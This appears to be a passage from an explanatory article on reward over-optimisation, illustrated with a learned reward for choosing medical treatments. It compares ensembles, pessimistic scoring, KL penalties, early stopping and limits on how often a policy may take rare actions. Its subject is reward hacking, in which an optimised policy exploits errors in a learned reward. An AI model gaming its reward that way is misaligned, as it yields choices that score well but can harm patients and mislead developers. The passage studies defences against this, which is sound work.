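Evaluators can also train several reward functions on the same data and distrust the scores where they disagree. Suppose five networks, trained on data that doesn't include treatment B, give it scores of 5, 2, 0, −1 and −3. The average is 0.6, so a policy that maximises the average chooses A. A more cautious policy uses the lowest score, −3, and prefers A by a wider margin.

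This takes more computing but doesn't involve patients. In McKinney and colleagues' grid, averaging five networks removed the worst effects of accidental peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, list ensembles and pessimistic adjustments among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. However, ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, according to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper cited in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026).

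An ensemble also can't reveal a mistake that all its members learned from the same records. Being cautious when the networks disagree can mean rejecting a better treatment, because they will disagree about any unusual one.

### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also stop training before the true reward starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the true reward reached at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. They could see when to stop because they could measure the true reward. A developer who can't measure it sees only the learned reward, which usually keeps rising.

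Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. The largest possible average gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3, and increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by roughly a quarter. Their experiments with language models fitted the formula closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

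This helps developers decide how to adjust an existing limit when they collect more data. It is less useful for preventing rare disasters because the formula concerns average gains. In the model, an answer that nobody has compared is also, on average, as good as any other, but treatments may be missing from hospital records because clinicians know they are dangerous.

KL divergence can also be small when the frequency of a rare action changes greatly. In the table above, the policy with λ at 1 chooses B about 50 times as often as clinicians do, but its divergence from their practice is only 0.16. Choosing the better of two sampled answers gives a larger divergence, 0.19, but can at most double how often B occurs.

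A stricter rule is to limit how much more often the policy may take any action. Suppose it may choose each treatment at most k times as often as clinicians do. For a single decision, its average reward error is then at most k times the average error on the records. Compared with the best policy that obeys the same rule, it can lose at most

2 × k × average error

The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the better one. When k is 10 and the error is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. In the example, the policy would choose B 1% of the time and lose 0.06.

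This bound needs no trial, but the evaluator has to know the reward's average error on the records and how often clinicians give each treatment to similar patients. The bound also gets weaker over a long stay. If each dose can be up to 10% more likely than under clinicians' practice, a given course of 18 doses can be up to 5.6 times as likely. So the guarantee, like off-policy evaluation, is useful only for policies close to current practice, and the best of these may be only slightly better than current care.
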